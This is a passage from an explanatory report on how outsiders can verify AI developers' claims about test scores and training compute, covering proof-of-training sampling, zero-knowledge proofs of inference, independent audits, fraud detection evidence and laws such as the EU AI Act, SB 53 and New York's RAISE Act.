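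Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed saving copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and checking only some of the transitions between them. Checking more transitions gives more assurance but takes more work.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapts this idea for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs. The developer keeps a training transcript, a record detailed enough for inspectors to re-run selected segments. Software built into the chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights (its parameters) from memory. The developer must then show that the training recorded in the transcript leads to the weights in the snapshot, which a transcript of an invented run would not do.

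Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, describe a recent version for scientific research:

1. The scientist publishes the training plan and starts the run, saving a checkpoint at the start of each short segment along with a list of the data used.
2. After each pass through the data, the scientist publishes one fingerprint that covers all the new checkpoints.
3. A random number that did not exist before then determines which segments the verifier will check.
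4. The verifier loads the starting checkpoint of each chosen segment, repeats the steps and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.

The single fingerprint in the second step comes from a Merkle tree, which combines the files' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. The scientist can prove that a checkpoint was among 1,024 files by revealing only ten other fingerprints. To allow for rounding, the verifier first repeats segments of its own training run and measures how far the results drift.

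In tests with 2,700 training runs, SciCheck rejected between 0% and 4.4% of the honest ones. It also compared statistics about each training step with those from the verifier's own run. Re-running segments of training could expose invented runs that copied genuine values, but comparing these statistics could not. The models had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, so the results do not show how the method would perform on a large language model. Checking the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per run, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trained its own model for comparison.

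Some early schemes could be forged with less work than honest training would have taken. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run is still an open problem.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a share f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs n segments at random. Each one is genuine with probability 1 − f, so the probability of finding at least one false segment is

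1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random segments catch the falsification with a probability of 95%, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05.

| Share of segments falsified | Segments needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a developer misreports a given share of the segments in a long run, the chance that checking 300 at random will catch it hardly depends on the total number of segments. In a run of 100,000 segments, checking 300 takes only 0.3% of the original compute. But a developer who trained on a benchmark's answers in ten of the 100,000 segments would escape detection about 97% of the time.

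The rule assumes that a re-run always exposes a false segment. If it does so only 80% of the time, checking 300 segments has a 91% chance of detecting falsification when 1% of segments are false. The developer must also not know which segments the verifier will choose, or it could run those honestly and invent the rest. Nguyen and colleagues note that revealing a fixed number of choices gradually during training is a weakness, presumably because the developer can count how many are left.

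A developer that can retry in secret will eventually escape detection. If each attempt has a 5% chance of escaping, it would need 20 attempts on average. Song addresses this problem in a scheme that checks randomly selected parts of the computation behind a model's answer. The developer can use its own commitment to calculate which parts will be checked, so it could discard an unfavourable selection and start again. If half of the computation is false, checking 5 parts gives a 95% chance of detection in a single attempt, but Song requires 105 to allow for an enormous number of secret retries. If 10% is false, the requirement rises from 29 parts to 691.

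To verify a compute figure, the verifier has to check that each segment in the training transcript starts from the weights at the end of the previous one. If the developer leaves out a segment, the weights on either side of the gap won't match. The verifier also has to check the first checkpoint separately, because a developer could conceal much of the compute by presenting a partly trained model as the starting point. Even a complete transcript covers only one run, so the verifier still needs compute reconciliation to look for other runs in the same data centre.

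### Proving a calculation without repeating it

Re-running a segment requires access to the model, which developers may refuse. A zero-knowledge proof allows a developer to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing secret numbers such as the model's weights.

Such proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a developer claims to have multiplied two tables of numbers, A and B, to get a third, C. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies B by r, and then multiplies A by the result. The verifier then compares this with C multiplied by r. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, computing C takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million. Zero-knowledge proofs combine similar random tests with commitments to the weights, so the verifier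 can check the relationship between the numbers without seeing them.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zkSNARKs to test scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Their software translates a model into a long list of equations and produces a proof for each answer. Together, the proofs show that a single model achieved the score, because they all contain the same fingerprint of the weights. For language models, the software needs a separate proof for every generated token.

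The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters. Generating one proof for it took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and required a 219-gigabyte file. At that speed, proving one-token answers to 500 questions would take 16 days on one machine. Checking a proof took 2.69 seconds.

Later systems can handle far larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg's system covers 4,096 tokens in one proof. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

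| Model | Parameters | Work covered | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 1 token | 2,781 s | 2.69 s |
| Llama 2, with zkLLM | 7 billion | 1 inference | 388 s | 2.36 s |
| Qwen2.5, with Solberg's system | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s |
| Llama 4 Maverick, with FlashProve | 401 billion, of which 16 billion are active per token | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | about 220 s | not given |

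The rows are not directly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and prove different things. By default, FlashProve checks only the next token after each text. Solberg's proofs cover a whole answer but are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights.

Proving an answer with Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating it and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Five hundred answers of that length would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one GPU. An auditor could afford that for a benchmark, but a company could hardly prove its answer to every customer's request.

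The proof also covers a slightly different model, because Solberg converts the original to whole numbers to get the exact arithmetic that proofs need. The converted Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. For two Qwen3 models, scores on MMLU and on a mathematics test stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. A proven score therefore applies to the developer's model only if the developer uses the converted version or accepts this difference.

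Training is much harder to prove because it involves so many tokens. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens, for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. At the slowest rate, proving a trillion-token run would take about 8,000 years on the same equipment. A verifier would have to choose random samples to check, and the sampling rule would apply again.

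### The deployed model and the choice of test

A signed or proven score applies to the model with a particular fingerprint, but customers may be using a different model. Llama 4's ranking and o3's announced score both came from versions or settings that differed from those of the released models. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in an enclave too. The enclave would load only a model whose fingerprint matches the audited model's, and it would sign each answer. South and colleagues suggest that customers challenge individual answers. The company would then have to prove that the audited model could have produced the challenged answer, but answers that nobody challenged would remain unverified.

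Matching weights are not enough, because a company can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, for example by shortening the hidden instructions it adds to each request or giving the model less time to reason. Song's scheme therefore includes the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing words in the commitment. With its default settings, the scheme still accepts an answer if just under half of the computation is wrong. Lowering that limit to 10% would require more than six times as many samples.

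None of these methods shows that the test was worth running. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. An enclave, for example, would have signed scores on SWE-bench Verified's broken tasks. Wohnig and colleagues describe how the choice of questions alone can decide a comparison. Suppose two models each solve half of a large set of tasks, but not the same half. If the test contains only tasks that the first solves and the second does not, the models score 100% and 0%, even though every fingerprint, signature and proof is valid.

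## Independent audits and their record against fraud

Even a valid proof does not show whether the developer chose a suitable test or disclosed its other runs. In many industries, people rely on auditors to judge such matters.

In an audit, an outsider checks an organisation's claims against evidence, whereas in an outside evaluation the outsider produces a new result. METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol came from an evaluation, because METR ran the model on tasks and calculated its own figures. It would have been an audit if METR had instead checked a score published by OpenAI against OpenAI's logs.

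A developer's reported score of 60% could be correct even if an evaluator measures 58%, because chance could explain the gap. Confirming the 60% would not show how the model would do on a better test.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "audit" more broadly to include both activities, provided that the outsider has deep access to non-public information. It calls checking a specific claim "verification" and gives a training compute figure as an example of something an auditor could verify.

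### How sure the auditor is, and about what

Accountants distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, for example that a score is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and concludes only that nothing came to its attention to suggest the score is wrong.

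For the chemistry test with 120 right answers out of 200, an auditor giving limited assurance might ask the head of testing how the team counted crashes, recalculate the percentage and compare it with the previous model's. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also obtain the log, count the verdicts, regrade a sample of answers and confirm which version of the model was tested. The auditor could still reach a wrong conclusion after all these checks. Readers told only that a report was "audited" can't tell how many of them the auditor did.

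In the phrase "in all material respects", an error is material if it could reasonably change a decision by someone who relies on the figure. Auditors of company accounts often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, but no fixed percentage would suit AI figures. A 1% error can determine whether a developer just below the EU's compute threshold must notify the AI Office, while even a doubling makes no difference for a model far below it. The auditor therefore has to say which decision it used to judge whether errors were material.

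### Tracing in both directions

An auditor can start from a figure in the report and look for its source, which accountants usually call "vouching". This finds unsupported figures, so it tests whether the report is correct. To test whether the report is complete, an auditor can start from the source and look for it in the report. Accountants usually call this "tracing", and it finds things that the report leaves out.

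| Reported figure | From the report back to the source | From the source forward to the report |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 68.0% on 200 questions | Find 136 correct verdicts in the log, regrade some of the answers and confirm the model version | List every run of this test on the company's computers and look for each one in the report |
| 5.76 million chip-hours of training | Find the job records and invoices for the hours in the total | List every job on the cloud company's invoices and check that the total includes it or that a stated rule excludes it |

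The 68.0% score is the best of the five runs from the first section. It passes the backward check because the model gave 136 right answers. An auditor who works forward from the list of jobs finds the four lower-scoring runs.

In the earlier example, training on 4,000 chips used a reported total of 9.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. Suppose the same model also trained for five days under another project name. The backward check reveals no error, because every hour in the reported total has a genuine invoice. The forward check reveals 480,000 chip-hours missing from that total. At the same utilisation, they add 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP and bring the total to 1.08 × 10²⁵, above the threshold.

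The forward check depends on who compiles the list of runs. If the testing team does, it can leave out runs it would rather not report. The auditor should instead use a record that someone else keeps for another purpose, such as a cloud company's bills. Even that record misses jobs run on computers the auditor doesn't know about.

Auditors usually check only a sample, and under the sampling rule from the previous section, a small sample will probably miss a rare falsehood.

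### Why fraud is harder to find than error

International Standard on Auditing 240, which covers fraud in company accounts, warns that auditors are more likely to miss a misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, because people who commit fraud try to hide it. They may forge documents, leave transactions out of the records or lie to the auditor. If several people collude, one may falsely confirm what another has told the auditor. The standard considers fraud by managers harder to detect than fraud by other employees, because managers can alter records or order staff to ignore the usual controls.

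In the chemistry example, an auditor who opens the log will quickly find the employee's mistyped 66%, since nobody has tried to hide it. But if the head of testing has changed 12 verdicts to match that figure and two colleagues confirm the result, the log and their accounts will match the report. To detect this, the auditor would have to regrade the answers, or rerun the model if the team had replaced the answers too.

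Interviews can sometimes expose such an arrangement. Baker and colleagues include them among the ways states could check each other's AI declarations. They reason that accomplices may contradict one another, but note that success depends on how well the accomplices can lie.

Critics can object that the warning in the standard is convenient for auditors, because it lowers what the public can expect of them. The difference between what the public expects and what auditors promise is called the expectation gap. The reasons for the warning are sound, but they do not explain failures by auditors who could have found the truth and had an incentive not to.

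### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on that incentive comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit of their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

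The rules already included several safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the measurements for a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

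The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit.
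- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 19% in that range.

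| All pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over repeated measurements | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or about 80%. The figures are differences between two shares, so they would understate the number of false readings if some auditors wrongly reported clean plants as dirty. Random changes in pollution between the two visits probably do not explain the gap, because they should raise some readings and lower others.

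Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants in the new system. Better auditors therefore cannot fully explain the improvement. The plants also responded, and their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and repeated readings would achieve little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win customers.

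The results may not fully apply to AI. An engineering college can remeasure a chimney's dust cheaply, and an auditor can rerun a chemistry test, but repeating a large training run would cost as much as the original. Even in Gujarat, false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors reporting 39% of dust readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeated measurements.

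The experiment weakens the argument that certification and rotation are enough to keep auditors honest when their customers pay them, because Gujarat had both and its auditors still produced unreliable reports.

### How frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analyses 2,402 cases, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audits exposed 15% of the cases, reviews by managers 13% and external audits 2%.

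External audits exposed few of the frauds even though 83% of the victims had external audits of their financial statements. A later table in the same report gives different proportions, probably because it covers only part of the sample. Of its 1,044 cases, tips exposed 33% and external audits 3.5%. The report's regional charts fit the headline figures better, but external audits come far behind tips in both the table and the headline figures.

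These figures cover only frauds that someone discovered, so they do not show that an external audit has a 2% chance of finding a fraud. They also leave out frauds that people decided not to attempt because an auditor was coming. The sample is unusual too. Each examiner described only the largest case they had investigated, the investigation had to be finished, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of the examiners, 59% worked in-house, and they may see more of the cases that begin with a tip to a colleague.

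External auditors may also have had no reason to look for many of these frauds, because the median loss was $104,000, which would be immaterial in a large company's accounts. In the later table, the median loss was $334,000 for frauds that external auditors found and $138,000 for those exposed by tips.

Most of the cases also differ from cases of falsified AI reports. In 90% of them, employees stole or misused their employer's assets, so the employer wanted to uncover the fraud. A developer that inflates a score is deceiving outsiders, and its managers may prefer not to find out. The closest category is financial statement fraud, which made up only 6% of cases but had a median size of $1 million.

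Unannounced checks look more promising than scheduled ones. ACFE found that median losses were 50% lower, and frauds 50% shorter, in organisations with surprise audits than in those without. This correlation may arise because well-run organisations are more likely to use surprise audits, but it agrees with the experience in Gujarat. In a surprise audit of an AI developer, the auditor could pick a published score at random and ask for its log the same day.

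### Levels of assurance for AI developers

Audits of AI developers are at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies whose systems are at most a year behind the best available.

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a starting point for all these companies |
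| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

Only the highest level of audit protects against a developer that sets out to deceive its auditor, and nobody can yet provide it. An honest audit that follows today's best practice can find mistakes and flawed methods, and may expose a clumsy falsification.

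The levels are a proposal. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that could gain from demand for audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and the certification company UL Solutions. According to the paper, being listed as an author does not imply agreement with all its claims.

Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties to the developer, and would impose a waiting period on people who move between the industry and auditing. They propose standard contract terms to make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for company auditors in 2002. Finally, they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

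Changing how auditors are paid is probably the most important of these ideas, because disclosure and certification resemble the safeguards that failed in Gujarat. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could choose the auditor and have a second one repeat part of the work. If the first auditor had approved five false figures and the second rechecked a random 20% of all the figures, there would be a 67% chance that the recheck included at least one of the false ones.

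But random assignment requires enough auditors to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, but few organisations can currently audit a leading AI developer, and some of them may already have contracts with that developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia and hire specialists as subcontractors. They recognise that the number of auditors has to grow fast without a loss of quality.

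The shortage is less serious for the figures discussed here than for audits of a whole company. Matching chip-hours to invoices is ordinary accounting work, and a chemist can regrade chemistry answers without knowing how language models work. But an auditor needs rarer skills to judge whether a test measures a dangerous ability, or whether the developer got the best performance out of its model.

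### What outsiders may see

Developers also object that an auditor would need to see trade secrets. A complete log may reveal how a model reasons, and the questions in a biological test may be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict contracts. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, and an AI system could summarise files that the company is not allowed to share. The public would get a shortened report, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator would get the full one.

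An auditor that reads the original records on site can trace in both directions, because it can choose any entry and follow it. Summaries do not allow this, because the auditor cannot match a reported score to a log it has not seen. An auditor that must work from summaries could ask to read a few originals it chooses, and it should list every refusal in its report.

Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information and products. When developers grant deeper access, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. The developer can also strongly influence when the work happens, what it covers, and whether the results are published.

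Such work can still be useful. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States have found safety problems before a model's release that the developer then fixed. But when a system card mentions an outside reviewer, readers should check which part the reviewer examined. Eleos AI Research's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview's welfare, for example, is not evidence that the test scores elsewhere in the card are accurate.

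*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for this background. An audit card would give an assessment's justifications, assumptions and limitations, along with six kinds of information about how it was carried out. To see how much of this existing reports disclose, the researchers scored 20 reports on leading models from October 2023 to February 2025. They gave each report 0 for no information on an item, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive.

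| Information | What a card for the chemistry score might state | Average score, from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried it out | The assessors' knowledge of chemistry and their earlier work | 0.75 |
| What they assessed | The model version, and what change would make the result obsolete | 1.25 |
| How they did it | The grading method and the rule for crashes | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Whether they saw the full log, and how long they had | 0.35 |
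| Integrity | Who selected them and who paid | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked their work, and how to report an error | 1.10 |

The reports disclosed least about selection and payment, the conditions that changed in Gujarat. Only three of the 20 reports gave any information on this. All three came from developers, and none from the seven reports by outside testers (METR, Apollo Research and government institutes). On access, seven of the 20 reports gave minimal information and none gave a comprehensive account.

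Staufer and colleagues scored disclosure, not the quality of the work, so an independent and careful tester could still get a zero. Their sample ends in early 2025, and reports may have improved since. A dishonest auditor could also fill in a card falsely, but the card would still give readers a specific claim to check, such as who paid for the audit.

### State measures, an accord and two pledges

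Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors.

A yearly audit suits company accounts, which cover a fixed period. AI systems change faster, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that findings expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds, and that major events such as new releases trigger fresh reviews. A finding about the chemistry score would lapse as soon as the developer replaced the model, while a chip-hour total for a finished training run would stay valid much longer.

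A registry can help customers check who an auditor is. But a registry alone doesn't stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did with certified auditors.

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is not legally enforceable, so legal penalties for false statements have to come from outside it. A signatory that dismissed a critical auditor would risk its reputation, but nobody could use the accord to stop the dismissal.

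Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to doing this regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

An embedded evaluator could be valuable for tracing forward, because someone who is present when the team runs a test five times will notice if the report mentions only one run. The evaluator must be able to see the list of jobs, and the public benefits only if the evaluator may publish its findings without the company's consent.

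Working so closely with a company can also make an evaluator less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial. The Gujarat auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed, but they visited each plant for only about three days a year. An evaluator who spends months among a developer's staff may be harder to keep impartial, even if a common fund pays their salary. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, although each new one would need time to learn where the company keeps its records.

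## Legal duties, penalties and whistleblowers

An auditor or embedded evaluator can report that a figure is false, but fining the developer takes a law. Most such laws require proof of more than an incorrect figure, because they punish lies more harshly than mistakes.

### Mistakes, carelessness and lies

Suppose the log of the chemistry test shows 60% and the developer publishes 66%. Whether the developer is liable can depend on why the scores differ and which legal standard applies.

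| What happened | Strict liability | Negligence | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee mistyped the score, and two colleagues who checked the report missed it | Liable | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| An employee mistyped the score, and nobody checked the report | Liable | Probably liable | Not liable |
| The head of testing noticed the mistake and left it | Liable | Liable | Liable |

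Under strict liability, a developer is liable if a figure it reported is false. Negligence means that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which a regulator can often prove by showing that nobody checked the report. Proving that the developer knew the figure was false is harder because it usually takes dated messages or a witness.

Some laws instead ban false statements but exempt those made in good faith. If the exemption also requires the statement to have been reasonable, the law has a similar effect to a negligence standard. A developer who sincerely believed the 66% figure but never compared it with the log would then probably not be exempt.

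Many laws also require the error to be material, which depends on its consequences. The difference between 60% and 66% is material if the developer treats models scoring 65% or higher as dangerous, but it may not be if the threshold is 90%.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act punishes both intentional and negligent violations. Under Article 91, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation that the act requires and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state a deadline and the possible fines. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what the lawyers send.

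If the reply is insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint independent experts for these evaluations and to request access to the model, including its source code.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any provider with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing access to a model, ignoring a request or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". If the Commission asks for every run of a test and a provider sends only the best of five, the answer is incomplete even if the score is correct.

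Article 101 does not limit fines to material errors, but the Commission must consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted. It must also share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission allows a 30% margin of error in compute estimates, so an honest estimate can be somewhat wrong without breaking the rules.

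The wording on incorrect information seems to apply to what a provider tells the Commission, so it may not cover an inflated score in a company's blog post. But the Commission can request that score and the log behind it. The provider must then correct the score or risk a fine for repeating it in its reply.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also summarise in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

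California's SB 53 bans all frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers.

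SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk does not cover every reported figure. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a chemical attack. The ban would cover a false score on a chemical weapons test, but probably not an inflated mathematics score. A false compute total matters mainly if it hides that a model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and the developer therefore fails to publish the required report.

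The good-faith exemption applies only to false statements. A large developer that forgets to publish a required summary can still face a penalty, the amount of which depends on how severe the violation is.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify which developers and models the law covers. The law counts compute from the original training run and later fine-tuning but does not mention synthetic data. A developer that leaves out the compute used to generate such data could argue that it misread the rule in good faith.

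New York's RAISE Act, whose current text is in the New York Legislature's *A. 9449*, contains the same ban and exemption. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (New York Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a statement with a new state office, which can charge $1,000 for each day that false information in it remains uncorrected. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, but the act does not require it to include test scores or compute totals.

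Both states reduced the penalties before finalizing these texts. A California State Assembly analysis shows that amendments to SB 53 lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that New York's maximums had been $10 million and $30 million. New York's earlier text apparently banned only "knowingly" false or misleading statements, according to the National Law Review. The new version carries much lower penalties, but violations should be easier to prove because the attorney general no longer has to show knowledge.

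One objection to such bans is that they encourage silence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that a company is safer saying nothing about catastrophic risk than saying something a court might find misleading. Large developers must still provide the required summaries, but they could stop giving interviews or publishing optional details. The good-faith exemption reduces this problem, since a company that checks its figures has little to fear from an honest mistake.

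### Investors

New York's act states that its duties add to those in other laws. A developer that sells shares to the public in the United States is subject to securities law, which can also cover figures unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Before a company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement describing its business. If the statement contains a material falsehood, buyers can sue the company under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, even if the falsehood was an honest mistake. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. For other public statements, investors usually rely on Rule 10b-5, which requires proof that the company intended to deceive them or, in most courts, was reckless.

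A fact is material here if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Six points on a small chemistry test are unlikely to be material, but a false score on a coding benchmark might be if the company's sales depend on it. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of shares and their price falls by 4% because such a score turns out to be false. The buyers would lose about $400 million, far more than the maximum penalty for a single violation in California or New York.

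| Law | Who must report what | State of mind | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models: documentation, and information that the Commission requests | Intention or negligence | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers: transparency reports, with risk assessments if they are large | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general |
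| RAISE Act | The same, plus an ownership and contact statement from large developers | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | New York's attorney general, and a state office for the ownership statement |
| US securities law | Companies selling shares to the public: a registration statement and regular reports | None for the company under section 11, intent or recklessness under Rule 10b-5 | No single limit, since damages depend on investors' losses | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors |

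### The Commission's first requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24.

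According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluations. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The safety requests are more relevant to test results, but the Commission has not named the companies that received them.

It is not entirely clear whether companies had to reply. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In a related procedure for AI systems, companies do not have to answer a simple request, though they can be fined for a false answer. But for general-purpose models, Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a request and makes no exception for simple ones.

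On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A month later, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Arab48 says these replies concerned safety and security, whereas Mondaq gives the figure of 30 for the requests about training data. None of these reports mentions a fine.

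### When a fine deters

A developer that considers only money will report honestly if the expected fine is larger than the gain from lying:

chance of being caught and fined × fine > gain

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million. If the company would gain €60 million from a false report, the fine deters it only if the chance of being caught and fined exceeds 10%. If the Commission discovers 20% of false reports and can prove intention or negligence in half of those cases, the chance is 10% and the expected fine equals the gain.

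The calculation uses the maximum fine, but the actual fine may be much lower. It also assumes that a company that is caught keeps the €60 million and suffers no other loss. Changing these assumptions changes the result:

| Assumption | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Maximum fine of €600 million | Above 10% |
| Fine of €150 million, a quarter of the maximum | Above 40% |
| Fine of €60 million, a tenth of the maximum | No chance is high enough |
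| Maximum fine, and the company loses the €60 million gain | Above 9.1% |
| Maximum fine, and the company loses €300 million of business through damage to its reputation | Above 6.7% |

The state penalties are too small to deter this company by themselves. Even if the company were certain to be caught, a gain of $60 million would exceed the penalties for up to 59 violations in California or 20 in New York. These laws therefore deter mostly through the publicity of a lawsuit and the company's other legal risks.

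In the model, the company is also a single decision-maker. Under all three AI laws the company pays the fines, but an employee whose bonus depends on a good score may decide to falsify it. Personal liability, such as directors' liability under section 11, gives the people who approve a report their own reason to check it.

### What employees know

Insiders are often needed to raise the chance of detection. The log and the report show the six-point gap, but only a few employees may know that the head of testing noticed it. If they discussed it only in person, an auditor will find no messages about it.

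Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and think they could help with every part of verification, from detecting false test results to finding hidden data centres. They are unsure how effective the programmes would be, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

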